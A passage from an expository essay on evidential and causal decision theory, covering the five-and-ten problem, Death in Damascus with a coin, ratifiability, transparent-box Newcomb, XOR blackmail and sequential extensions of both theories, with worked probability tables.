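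The replies seem right that a deliberating agent can have probabilities for its acts. But Levi and Spohn are also right that an agent's opinion about what it will do should not determine which options it can evaluate. EDT violates this requirement if we define it with the ratio formula, because an agent that is certain it will not take an action then cannot evaluate that action.

### A uniform prior as a formal device

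One can treat Di Lavore and Román's uniform action prior as a device for calculating V(a), without claiming that the agent considers its actions equally likely. Replacing line 1 of the two-bills program with "action ← UNIFORM{five, ten}" gives V(five) = 5 and V(ten) = 10. Spohn could accept this device, since the probabilities in line 1 no longer represent anyone's opinion.

Drawing the action uniformly does no harm when the prior would cancel anyway. In the smoking lesion, however, a uniform draw would replace the line that makes the action depend on the gene. The gene then has probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, which gives the values that CDT uses. To keep the connection, the program must first draw the action uniformly and then draw the gene with a probability that depends on the action, such as 0.8 or 0.2. The programmer therefore needs to know the probability of the gene given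 each action before writing the program, and the uniform prior does not supply it.

### Small random errors

Another remedy is to give every action a small chance of happening by mistake. If the agent takes the $5 with probability ε > 0, observing that action leaves weight ε on the $5 outcome. Dividing by the validity, which is also ε, gives an expected payoff of $5, however small ε is.

Whether this remedy works depends on what the mistakes are like. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also make it insane. Suppose the left path is worth 6 and the right path 10, insanity costs 100, and the chance of a ray is one in a billion. The agent is insane in every run in which it goes right, so V(right) = −90 and it keeps going left. The rarity of cosmic rays does not help,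 just as the rarity of lapses did not help the smoker. Uncertainty about the situation does not solve the problem either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still choose wrongly if it does face it.

Epsilon-exploration instead makes the errors deliberate and harmless. If the agent also goes right at random once in a million runs, without any damage, these runs outnumber those caused by cosmic rays by a thousand to one, and V(right) rises to about 9.9. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

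However, an unpredictable action may have different consequences from the same action as a settled habit. In another example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may not think it worth punishing. But the interviewer would reject an agent with a policy of stealing. An agent that learns only from its random thefts will therefore overestimate the value of stealing.

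*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar failure with the two bills. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own output, and improves them over time. A predictor with the same information as the agent offers it a large reward for being predicted to take the $5, say $100 times the predicted probability. The predictor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so the reward in a given round doesn't depend on which bill the agent takes, and the $10 always seems $5 better. The agent learns to take the $10 almost every time and ends up with little more than $10 a round, when it could have had about $105 by almost always taking the $5.

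Errors that are independent of everything else work like interventions, so they bring EDT's recommendations closer to CDT's. In the smoking table, they correspond to the row in which both groups lapse equally often. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem can detect an agent's settled intention with 80% accuracy but cannot detect its errors. For an agent that intends to take both boxes, taking one box is worth $2 and taking both is worth $3. For an agent that intends to take one box, the values are $8 and $9. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in either case, whereas it is usually said to recommend taking one. A defender of EDT who adopts this remedy has to accept that change or explain why the errors should be predictable.

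### Errors that shrink to zero

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, an Alignment Forum post, tries to get the benefit of errors without having the agent make any. It starts from the observation that an agent's certainty that it will take the $5 is extremely unstable, because its estimates for both bills become correct as soon as it gives taking the $10 any positive probability. The post therefore requires the agent's conditional estimates to be limits of estimates from situations in which every possibility has a positive probability. Game theorists use a similar idea, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, to rule out strategies that make sense only if nobody ever makes a mistake.

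The agent consults a conditional oracle, an idealised device that reports whether the agent is more likely to succeed given one action or the other. Taking the $10 is better in every situation near the limit, so it is also better in the limit. The post proves that an agent with two actions always takes the $10.

The method can fail with three actions, as the post's author later found. The proposal splits the choice into two steps. In the counterexample, the first step either takes a utility of 0 or passes control to the second step, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. In one stable solution, the first step passes control and the second always chooses 1/2. Suppose that errors are very rare, but that in 80% of the runs in which the second step would choose 1, the first step mistakenly takes 0. The value of choosing 1 is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, which is less than 1/2. This stays true as the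 errors shrink to zero, because only their relative frequencies matter. The author compares such errors to irrational threats that have probability zero but still affect the choice.

A commenter proposes that the agent should take any action to which its model of the world assigns probability zero. A correct model could then never assign zero to an available action. But no probability is correct if assigning zero causes the agent to take the action and assigning anything else causes it not to. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes the more general thesis that one cannot always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent does not randomise.

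### Primitive conditional probability

The remaining remedy is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi each developed theories in the 1950s in which conditional probabilities are basic. The ratio formula is replaced by a multiplication rule,

P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A),

which gives the same answers as before when P(A) is positive. If P(A) is zero, P(B | A) can still have a value. An agent can be certain that it will not take the $5 and also certain that it would have $5 if it did. EDT can then compare the bills without random errors. Even someone who agrees with Levi and Spohn could use it, since V(a) needs only probabilities conditional on acts, and not probabilities of the acts themselves.

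The drawback is that consistency alone does not determine the new values. If P(A) is zero, the multiplication rule becomes 0 = P(B | A) × 0, which allows any value of P(B | A). An agent that is certain it will take the $5 could assign probability 1 to getting nothing if it takes the $10, and the five-and-ten problem would return. Ruling this out requires a further principle about which conditional probabilities are reasonable. A commenter in the discussion of conditional oracles makes the same point about agents that use proofs, saying that some conditionals about actions of probability zero are garbage, others are exactly what the agent needs, and the hard part is defining which are which.

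For the two bills, line 2 of the program is a good candidate. It specifies a payoff for each action, including the one that never occurs, so we can read the value of the $5 from it without observing anything. The smoking program has no such line, because it gives the probability of smoking given the gene and not the reverse. If the agent never smokes, someone has to supply the probability of the gene given that she does. EDT recommends smoking if this number is 0.5 and abstaining if it is 0.8, the figure for the original population. But that figure describes people who sometimes smoke, and it is unclear why it should apply to someone who is certain she never will.

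## Death in Damascus with a coin

In Death in Damascus, an agent's choice of either option is evidence that the other would have been better. A merchant meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where he will be and will wait in that city, so the merchant survives only if the prediction is wrong. In the traditional story he flees, and Death is waiting in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces versions of the tale back to the ninth century. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used it in the 1978 paper that introduced CDT.

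Di Lavore and Román give survival a utility of 1000 and the journey a utility of −1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

Suppose Death is a perfect predictor. As in Newcomb's problem, a program can draw the prediction and the merchant's city separately and discard every run in which they differ. The merchant dies in all the remaining runs, with a utility of 0 if he stays and −1 if he flees, because of the journey. EDT therefore recommends staying.

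If Death is right with probability r about either choice, staying is worth 1000(1 − r) and fleeing is worth 1 less, so the recommendation does not change. It can change if Death predicts one choice better than the other. If Death finds 99% of the people who stay and 98% of those who flee, staying is worth 10 and fleeing is worth 19.

### Unstable advice from CDT

Let q be the merchant's probability that Death is in Aleppo. His choice has no effect on where Death is, so CDT uses the same q for both options:

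U(stay) = 1000q

U(flee) = 999(1 − q) − q = 999 − 1000q.

Fleeing is better if q is below 0.4995, and staying is better if q is above it. But q depends on what the merchant expects to do. If Death is a perfect predictor and the merchant is sure he will stay, then q is 0, so fleeing is worth 999 and staying is worth 0. If he is sure he will flee, then q is 1, so staying is worth 1000 and fleeing is worth −1. Whichever option he is sure he will take, the other option looks better. This does not happen in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better by the same amount whatever the agent expects to do.

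EDT's advice is stable because V(stay) and V(flee) already account for the evidence each choice gives about where Death is. However, an evidential decision theorist who relies on the tickle defence can lose this stability. Suppose Death bases the prediction on the merchant's inclination, which the merchant can observe. His choice then gives him no further evidence about where Death is. If he feels inclined to stay, staying is worth 0 and fleeing 999, and he faces the same problem as a follower of CDT.

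### A coin that Death cannot predict

Di Lavore and Román then let the merchant toss a fair coin and flee if it lands heads. Death can predict that the merchant will use the coin but not how it will land. Their program draws the merchant from a population in which a third of people always stay, a third always flee and a third toss a coin. Death knows which kind of merchant he faces, and if the merchant is the kind who tosses a coin, Death tosses a separate coin to choose a city. In the right-hand column below, the merchant's city comes before Death's.

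| | Statement | Subdistribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strategy ← UNIFORM{stay, flee, toss} | 1/3 for each strategy |
| 2 | death ← CASE strategy OF stay ↦ Damascus; flee ↦ Aleppo; toss ↦ UNIFORM{Damascus, Aleppo} | 1/3 (stay, Damascus) + 1/3 (flee, Aleppo) + 1/6 (toss, Damascus) + 1/6 (toss, Aleppo) |
| 3 | coin ← UNIFORM{heads, tails} | each combination splits into two halves |
| 4 | city ← CASE (strategy, coin) OF (stay, any) ↦ Damascus; (flee, any) ↦ Aleppo; (toss, heads) ↦ Aleppo; (toss, tails) ↦ Damascus | the same weights, each with the merchant's city |
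| 5 | OBSERVE(strategy = toss) | 1/12 for each of the four pairs of cities |
| 6 | utility ← CASE (city, death) OF … as in the table of utilities | 1/12 (Damascus, Damascus, 0) + 1/12 (Damascus, Aleppo, 1000) + 1/12 (Aleppo, Damascus, 999) + 1/12 (Aleppo, Aleppo, −1) |
| 7 | RETURN(utility) | 1/12 (0) + 1/12 (1000) + 1/12 (999) + 1/12 (−1) |

The validity is 4/12 = 1/3, so each utility has probability 1/4 after normalisation. The mean is

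(0 + 1000 + 999 − 1) / 4 = 499.5.

If line 5 observes "stay" or "flee" instead, the mean is 0 or −1, so EDT recommends tossing the coin.

Di Lavore and Román give the value of tossing as 445.5 in both the short and long versions of their paper. This is an arithmetical or typographical error, since their stated utilities add up to 1998, a quarter of which is 499.5. The error does not affect the recommendation. A table in the long version also swaps the utilities of dying in the two cities, giving −1 for Damascus and 0 for Aleppo. The mean for tossing is still 499.5 with these figures, but EDT would recommend fleeing from a perfect predictor, which contradicts the paper's text.

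Tossing a fair coin has an expected utility of 499.5 wherever Death goes. If Death is in Damascus, the merchant gets 0 or 999 with equal probability, and if Death is in Aleppo, he gets 1000 or −1 with equal probability. A biased coin is worse if Death knows the bias and goes to the city the merchant is more likely to choose. If the coin sends him to Aleppo 40% of the time, Death waits in Damascus and the expected utility of tossing is 0.4 × 999 = 399.6.

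The coin helps only if Death cannot predict how it lands. Armendt mentions a version by Paul Weirich in which Death punishes people who randomise by finding them wherever they are. Line 2 would then have to put Death in the same city as the tosser. Tossing would be worth −0.5, the average of 0 and −1, and EDT would again recommend staying.

### Observing the strategy or the city

Line 5 observes the merchant's strategy. One could just as well think that his action is being in one city or the other, and observe the variable "city" instead. If the program observes that he is in Damascus, the runs that remain have these weights:

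- 1/3 for merchants who always stay, all of whom die.
- 1/12 for tossers who die in Damascus.
- 1/12 for tossers who survive because Death is in Aleppo.

The validity is 1/2 and the mean utility is (1/12 × 1000) / (1/2), or about 166.7. The same calculation gives about 165.7 for Aleppo. EDT now recommends being in Damascus, by a margin of 1. It cannot recommend tossing the coin because tossing is not a value of the variable "city".

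The figures also depend on the population. If a share s of merchants toss a coin and the rest divide evenly between staying and fleeing, being in Damascus is worth 500s and being in Aleppo is worth 500s − 1. The 500s term comes from the chance that a merchant in either city got there by tossing a coin. When the program conditions on the strategy instead of the city, the shares of the three strategies cancel, as the action prior did for the student deciding whether to study.

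EDT conditions on the action but does not specify which variable in a program represents it. The sensible choice is the variable the agent controls when he decides, which here is the strategy, provided the merchant will obey the coin. Suppose the coin has landed heads, which sends him to Aleppo, and he considers staying in Damascus instead. If Death predicted only that he would toss, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so staying is worth 500 and going to Aleppo 499. But a merchant who ignores heads stays in Damascus however the coin lands, and Death may have predicted that too. The program has no run in which a merchant tosses the coin and ignores it, so it cannot evaluate this option.

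### Ratifiability

Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best given the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. Skyrms makes this precise using states K that the agent cannot influence. The value of an act B, given a decision to do A, is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × U(B, K),

where the sum runs over the states. A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. The value of A given A is its ordinary news value V(A), but the formula evaluates the alternatives with the probabilities that go with A rather than their own.

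In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and prizes of $1 and $10, an agent who has decided on one box expects $10 from one box and $11 from two. After deciding on two boxes, she expects nothing from one box and $1 from two. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, so Jeffrey's condition brings EDT into agreement with CDT. For the merchant, with Death perfect at predicting the strategy, the values are:

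| Decision | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Value of tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 999 | 499.5 |
| Flee | 1000 | −1 | 499.5 |
| Toss | 500 | 499 | 499.5 |

Neither city is ratifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual view that tossing is ratifiable, as long as Death cannot predict the coin. That is correct if travel is free, since all three options are then worth 500 to someone who has decided to toss. With a travel cost of 1, tossing is not ratifiable, because it is worth 499.5 to that person and staying is worth 500. It would be ratifiable if Death went to Aleppo with probability 0.4995 rather than 0.5 when facing someone who tosses. Under Di Lavore and Román's assumptions, no option is ratifiable, although EDT without the ratifiability condition strongly favours tossing.

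A rule to choose a ratifiable act gives no recommendation in such a case, and in other cases it can permit too many acts. In Skyrms's Nice Demon problem, one act pays 1 and the other pays 2, but each pays only if a perfect predictor has foreseen it. Both acts are ratifiable, and EDT recommends the one that pays 2. Under CDT, an agent who begins 90% confident that she will choose the act that pays 1 values it at 0.9 and the other at 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so she has no reason to change her mind. Skyrms uses this example to prove that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation eventually brings the evidential and causal values into agreement from every starting point.

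Another objection is that Jeffrey's condition supports two-boxing only if the act provides no further evidence about the prediction once the decision is known. Jeffrey reported a counterexample by Bas van Fraassen, in which someone plays the prisoner's dilemma against her clone. Each player does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If the clones are alike even in how they fail to carry out their decisions, a player who decides to confess but then stays silent has evidence that her clone is silent too. Their acts therefore remain correlated even once the decision is known, so confessing may not be ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense.

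Joyce objects that the reason for wanting ratifiable acts is causal, so a theory that requires them is no longer purely evidential. Skyrms's definition supports this objection, because applying it requires first identifying the states that the agent cannot influence. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed degrees of ratifiability, which can rank options even when none is fully ratifiable. With two options, the degree for A is U(A | A) − U(B | A). Without the coin, staying scores 0 − 999 = −999 and fleeing scores −1 − 1000 = −1001, so the merchant should stay. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 1 and one-boxing scores −1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an option the agent is going to take and that has better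 prospects than all the others.

### Deliberation that settles on a probability

Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the smoker's probabilities shifted towards whichever act looked better, also works with the values that CDT assigns. Let p now be the merchant's probability that he will flee. Without the coin, and with a perfect predictor, q equals p, so fleeing is better than staying by 999 − 2000p under CDT. A simple rule adds a fixed multiple k of this difference to p at each step:

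new p = p + k × (999 − 2000p).

Starting from p = 0.9, the size of k determines the path:

| k | Probability of fleeing at each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.76, 0.70, … | approaches 0.4995 steadily |
| 0.0009 | 0.90, 0.18, 0.76, 0.29, … | approaches 0.4995 from alternate sides |
| 0.001 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.90, 0.10, … | never settles |

The rule is an example of what Skyrms calls dynamics that seek the good, which raise the probability of an act exactly when it looks better than the agent's current expectation. Armendt notes that in Death in Damascus, continuous dynamics of this kind always settle, while discrete ones may oscillate unless their steps shrink over time. In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of process makes a follower of CDT nearly certain that she will take both boxes.

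At p = 0.4995, both cities are worth 499.5 and the merchant has no reason to adjust p further. Causal decision theorists disagree about what this resting point means for choice:

- Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person must always be in such an equilibrium. Acting with these probabilities amounts to carrying out a mixed act, which here is fleeing with probability 0.4995.
- Joyce holds that an agent should use all free information before choosing. Deliberation keeps producing free information until it reaches equilibrium, and the agent may then pick either city.
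- Armendt thinks CDT needs neither requirement. Its advice is correct at every moment for the beliefs the agent has at that moment, and someone who has to stop deliberating early should follow the latest advice.

These positions differ less in practice than in theory. Armendt recommends that an agent who recognises this kind of problem "just pick", and thinks Arntzenius and Joyce could accept this as a rule of thumb. Arntzenius, unlike Joyce and Armendt, counts foreseeable regret against a choice. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject the equilibrium approach because they think deliberation should settle on an option rather than a probability.

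The merchant can expect 499.5 from the tie only if Death cannot predict how he will break it. If Death can, Death will be in whichever city he picks, and he will get 0 or −1. Yet CDT never recommends paying for a coin to break the tie, because for any q the better of the two cities is worth at least 499.5, the value of a free coin toss. EDT would have him pay anything up to 499.5 for the coin. This seems to favour EDT, although a causal decision theorist can reply that paying for a coin does not change where Death is.

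Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT gives bad advice in unstable cases. In one example, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and doubts that she will shoot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Her present probability that she would hit is above 0.5, so CDT recommends shooting. The probability of hitting given that she shoots is below 0.5, so EDT recommends against it, and Egan agrees. Armendt replies that Egan applies CDT's advice after the beliefs behind it have changed. Once Mary expects to shoot, she should expect to miss, and CDT then recommends against shooting. If she then expects to refrain, CDT recommends shooting again. Armendt's reply defends each recommendation, but Mary's choice still depends on when she stops thinking.

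The path of deliberation can also determine where it ends. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a very good predictor has filled a red and a green box according to its prediction, and a transparent box always holds £100. The agent may take only one of the three boxes.

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
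| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent thinks all three predictions are equally likely, CDT recommends red, which has an expected value of £103.33. But if she becomes sure that she will take red, green is better, and if she then becomes sure of green, the transparent box is better. Once she is sure of the transparent box, all three options are worth £100, so she has no reason to change her mind. If she instead adjusts her probabilities in small steps that seek the good, they move towards 2/3 for red and 1/3 for green. At those probabilities, red and green are each worth £110 and the transparent box is worth £100. Under EDT with a perfect predictor, red is worth £120, green £70 and the transparent box £100, so EDT recommends red without any intermediate steps.

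## Choosing after an observation, and choosing more than once

In most of the decision problems so far, the agent learns nothing about its situation before it chooses. An agent that does learn something can update on it and then choose an action. It can instead choose a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every observation it might make, and judge that policy by its average result. Under EDT, the two methods can lead to opposite choices. An agent that acts several times must also decide whether to treat only its next action as evidence or its later actions as well.

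### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, so the agent sees whether the large prize is there before choosing. On the usual view, EDT then recommends taking both, because the choice provides no further evidence about their contents. Di Lavore and Román conclude that EDT still recommends taking only one.

The two verdicts come from programs that differ by one line. The program below adds line 4 to the one Di Lavore and colleagues wrote for an opaque box and an 80% accurate predictor. The prediction comes before the choice in the right-hand column.

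| | Statement | Subdistribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prediction ← UNIFORM{one, two} | 0.5 (one) + 0.5 (two) |
| 2 | choice ← UNIFORM{one, two} | 0.25 for each of the four combinations |
| 3 | correctness ← … as before; OBSERVE(correctness = true) | 0.20 (one, one) + 0.05 (one, two) + 0.05 (two, one) + 0.20 (two, two) |
| 4 | OBSERVE(prediction = one) | 0.20 (one, one) + 0.05 (one, two) |
| 5 | OBSERVE(choice = one) | 0.20 (one, one) |
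| 6 | payoff ← … as before; RETURN(payoff) | 0.20 (10) |

Line 4 represents the agent seeing a full box. One-boxing is then worth $10 and two-boxing $11. Without line 4, the values are $8 and $3, as they were for the opaque box. If the agent sees an empty box instead, line 4 becomes OBSERVE(prediction = two), and the values are $0 and $1.

Two-boxing therefore earns $1 more whatever the agent sees, but $5 less on average, because one-boxers see a full box 80% of the time and two-boxers only 20%.

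Di Lavore and Román's rule averages over what the agent sees, but it compares only two actions. An agent that can see the boxes could also respond differently to a full box and an empty one, which gives it four policies. Suppose the program draws one of these policies, works out the choice from the policy and the prediction, and applies the same 80% test. After normalisation, the policies have these values:

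| Policy | Full box | Empty box | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | 0.8 × $10 | 0.2 × $0 | $8 |
| Always take both | 0.2 × $11 | 0.8 × $1 | $3 |
| Take one if full, both if empty | 0.5 × $10 | 0.5 × $1 | $5.50 |
| Take both if full, one if empty | 0.5 × $11 | 0.5 × $0 | $5.50 |

Always taking one box is the best policy, but it requires the agent to give up $1 even when it sees that the other box is empty. The last policy in the table makes every prediction false. If the predictor were perfect, conditioning would reject every run with this policy, and the policy's value would be undefined.

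The ranking depends on what the predictor tries to predict. Suppose it considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and fills the box if it expects the agent to take only that box. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, an agent that takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = $8.20. This beats the $8 from always taking one box, because the agent now also collects the $1 when the box is empty.

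### XOR blackmail

Updating lowers the agent's average payoff both in the transparent-box problem and in XOR blackmail. It makes EDT agree with CDT in the first problem and disagree with it in the second.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is true. A blackmailer knows whether it is true and can perfectly predict what she will do. The blackmailer sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house has the damage or she will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. This kind of condition is called an "exclusive or", or XOR. The letter explains all this honestly, and paying would not repair any damage.

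| | Statement | Subdistribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | damage ← 0.01 yes + 0.99 no | 0.01 (yes) + 0.99 (no) |
| 2 | policy ← UNIFORM{pay, refuse} | 0.005 (yes, pay) + 0.005 (yes, refuse) + 0.495 (no, pay) + 0.495 (no, refuse) |
| 3 | letter ← CASE (damage, policy) OF (yes, refuse) ↦ sent; (no, pay) ↦ sent; otherwise ↦ none | the same four weights, each with or without a letter |
| 4 | OBSERVE(letter = sent) | 0.005 (yes, refuse) + 0.495 (no, pay) |

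Once the letter has arrived, only two combinations of her choice and the house's condition remain possible. If the program then observes that she pays, the house is certainly sound and she loses $1,000. If it observes that she refuses, the house certainly has the damage and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying.

Deleting line 4 reverses the recommendation. The values are now those of the two policies, before she knows whether a letter will come:

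V(refuse) = 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,000

V(pay) = 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −10,990.

The house has a 1% chance of termites under either policy. The policy only affects whether a letter arrives. Someone who would pay receives one whenever her house is sound, which is 99% of the time, while someone who would refuse receives one only when it has termites. After the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying the $1,000 because paying is evidence that her house is sound. CDT recommends refusing because paying has no effect on termites.

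She could lose much more than the extra $990. Once she has the letter, EDT recommends paying any demand below $1,000,000. If the blackmailer asked for $999,999, the policy of paying would cost her about $1,000,000 on average, a hundred times as much as the policy of refusing.

The problem does not depend on a perfect predictor. Suppose the blackmailer predicts her response correctly 80% of the time, whether she pays or refuses. Given the letter, the probability of damage is about 0.0025 if she pays and 0.039 if she refuses. Paying is worth about −$3,500 and refusing about −$38,800, so EDT still recommends paying. But a policy of refusing is worth −$10,000, which is better than the −$10,794 for a policy of paying.

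### Whether to choose a policy before updating

The best argument for choosing policies is that an agent that updates before choosing has a reason to restrict its own later choices. Before any letter arrives, the homeowner would pay up to $990 to make herself unable to pay. An agent that expects to take both transparent boxes would pay up to $5 to make a binding promise to take only one, if the predictor will take the promise into account. Neither agent expects its desires to change or expects to learn anything false. A decision rule seems defective if an agent that follows it has to pay for protection against its own later choices. An agent that chooses a policy and sticks to it does not need this protection.

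The objection is that an agent that sticks to the policy can give up money for nothing. An agent in front of a full transparent box knows that taking both boxes yields $11 and taking one yields $10. The $8 average for one-boxing includes cases in which the box is empty, and the agent can see that this box is full. As with the opaque box, someone who thinks the agent should take both boxes can still agree that it would have been wise to bind itself earlier.

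Choosing a policy also requires probabilities from before the observation, and what these should be is not always clear. In the Newcomb program, a lopsided prior on the prediction can reverse the recommendation even without line 4. An agent that first hears of the game while looking at a full box has no earlier estimate of how likely the box was to be full, but its choice of policy may depend on one.

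XOR blackmail is less vulnerable to these objections. If p is the probability of damage, a policy of paying costs (1 − p) × $1,000 more than refusing, so refusing is better for every p below 1. The homeowner who refuses also gives up only good news, whereas the agent that takes one transparent box leaves behind money it can see.

### Evidence from the next action or from the whole policy

So far the agent has made only one choice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter 2018, first presented in 2015) extends EDT and CDT to agents that act repeatedly. At each step, the agent takes an action a and then perceives something, the percept e, which has utility u(e). The environment has a hidden state s, such as the contents of a box or an infection, which may influence both the percepts and the agent's actions. The agent has a model μ that assigns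 probabilities to hidden states, actions and percepts. Every action must have a positive probability in every hidden state, which avoids the problem of zero validity.

The agent acts a fixed number of times and wants the highest total utility. Let h be the history of actions and percepts so far, π the policy it plans to follow, and h′ the history after the next action and percept. If the agent treats only its next action as evidence, the value of a is

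V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h′)],

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e. V(h′) is the value of the action that π selects after h′, and is zero once the agent has no steps left. Everitt and colleagues call this sequential action-evidential decision theory.

The agent could also treat its later actions as evidence. The value of a is then

V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(h′)],

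where conditioning on π means keeping only the runs in which every later action agrees with the policy. This is sequential policy-evidential decision theory. The two theories agree when only one decision remains.

Both theories require the policy to be time-consistent, which means that the action it selects after each history must have the highest value at that point. Without this requirement, a policy-evidential agent could try to make rain less likely by planning to do something highly improbable if it rained. The requirement usually rules out such a plan, because the improbable action would not be the best one if it did rain.

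Conditioning on a policy differs from choosing a policy before updating. A policy-evidential agent conditions on the history h as well as on its later actions, so after seeing a full box, it takes both boxes.

### Why CDT has only one sequential form

For CDT, the agent intervenes on its next action:

V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h′)],

where do(a) stands for the intervention. One could try to define a second version by intervening on every later action too, but Everitt and colleagues prove that it would be the same theory. To see why, expand the probability over the hidden states:

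μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σ μ(s | h) × μ(e | s, h, a).

Intervening on the later actions removes their probabilities from the model. The probabilities of the later percepts remain, but they sum to one, which leaves the formula above. Observing the later actions instead gives information about s, because their probabilities depend on s.

In the action-evidential theory, the corresponding formula has μ(s | h, a) in place of μ(s | h). CDT and the action-evidential theory therefore differ only in whether the next action changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. A modeller can remove this difference by merging all the hidden states into one and treating the remaining uncertainty as chance in the environment. The merged model gives the same probabilities for actions and percepts, so merging doesn't change what either evidential theory recommends, but it makes CDT recommend the same actions as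 the action-evidential theory. To apply CDT, the modeller has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for this.

### Looking into the box and signing a contract

Everitt and colleagues apply the three theories to variants of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a 99% accurate predictor. In one variant, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. It has six policies, with these values in dollars:

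| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one only if empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one only if full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

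The first row shows how the evidential theories differ. The decision to look gives no evidence about the box, so an action-evidential agent assigns probability 0.5 to seeing a full box, even if it plans to take one box afterwards. A policy-evidential agent counts that plan as evidence and assigns probability 0.99.

However, the plan to look and then take one box is not time-consistent. Once the agent has seen what is in the box, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whether the box is full ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) or empty. Both evidential theories therefore recommend taking one box without looking. An action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and a policy-evidential agent up to $979,000. An agent that could commit itself to taking one box would have no reason to avoid looking. CDT recommends two-boxing and is indifferent about looking.

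In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract under which it owes $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If it signs, the predictor expects it to take one box.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
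| Don't sign, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, so they do not buy the contract. A causal agent knows that it will take both boxes unless something stops it, and signing causes the predictor to fill the box, so it pays the $300,000. Not signing is worth $501,000 to it if the box is equally likely to be full or empty, as the model assumes. A causal agent that put the probability of a full box above 0.699 would not sign.

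### A kitten and a doctor

Everitt and colleagues replace the gene in the smoking lesion with a parasite that makes people like cats and also makes them ill. As with the gene, half of all people have it. Of those with the parasite, 80% pet a kitten when they meet one, compared with 20% of those without it. Petting is worth 1 and illness −10. In the one-step problem, EDT values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, while CDT values them at −4 and −5.

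In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and cures the parasite. If the agent does not go, it meets a kitten for certain if it is healthy but only with probability 0.2 if it has the parasite. Both evidential theories recommend against petting any kitten. They disagree about the doctor:

| | Value of staying away | Value of the doctor | Recommendation |
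|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | −4 | See the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | −4 | Stay away |

The action-evidential agent expects to meet a kitten with probability 0.6. If it meets one and does not pet it, its probability of having the parasite falls to 1/21. If it meets none, it certainly has the parasite. Staying away from the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. Everitt and colleagues explain that the policy-evidential agent treats its policy of not petting a kitten as evidence from the start that it is healthy, so seeing the doctor seems less worthwhile.

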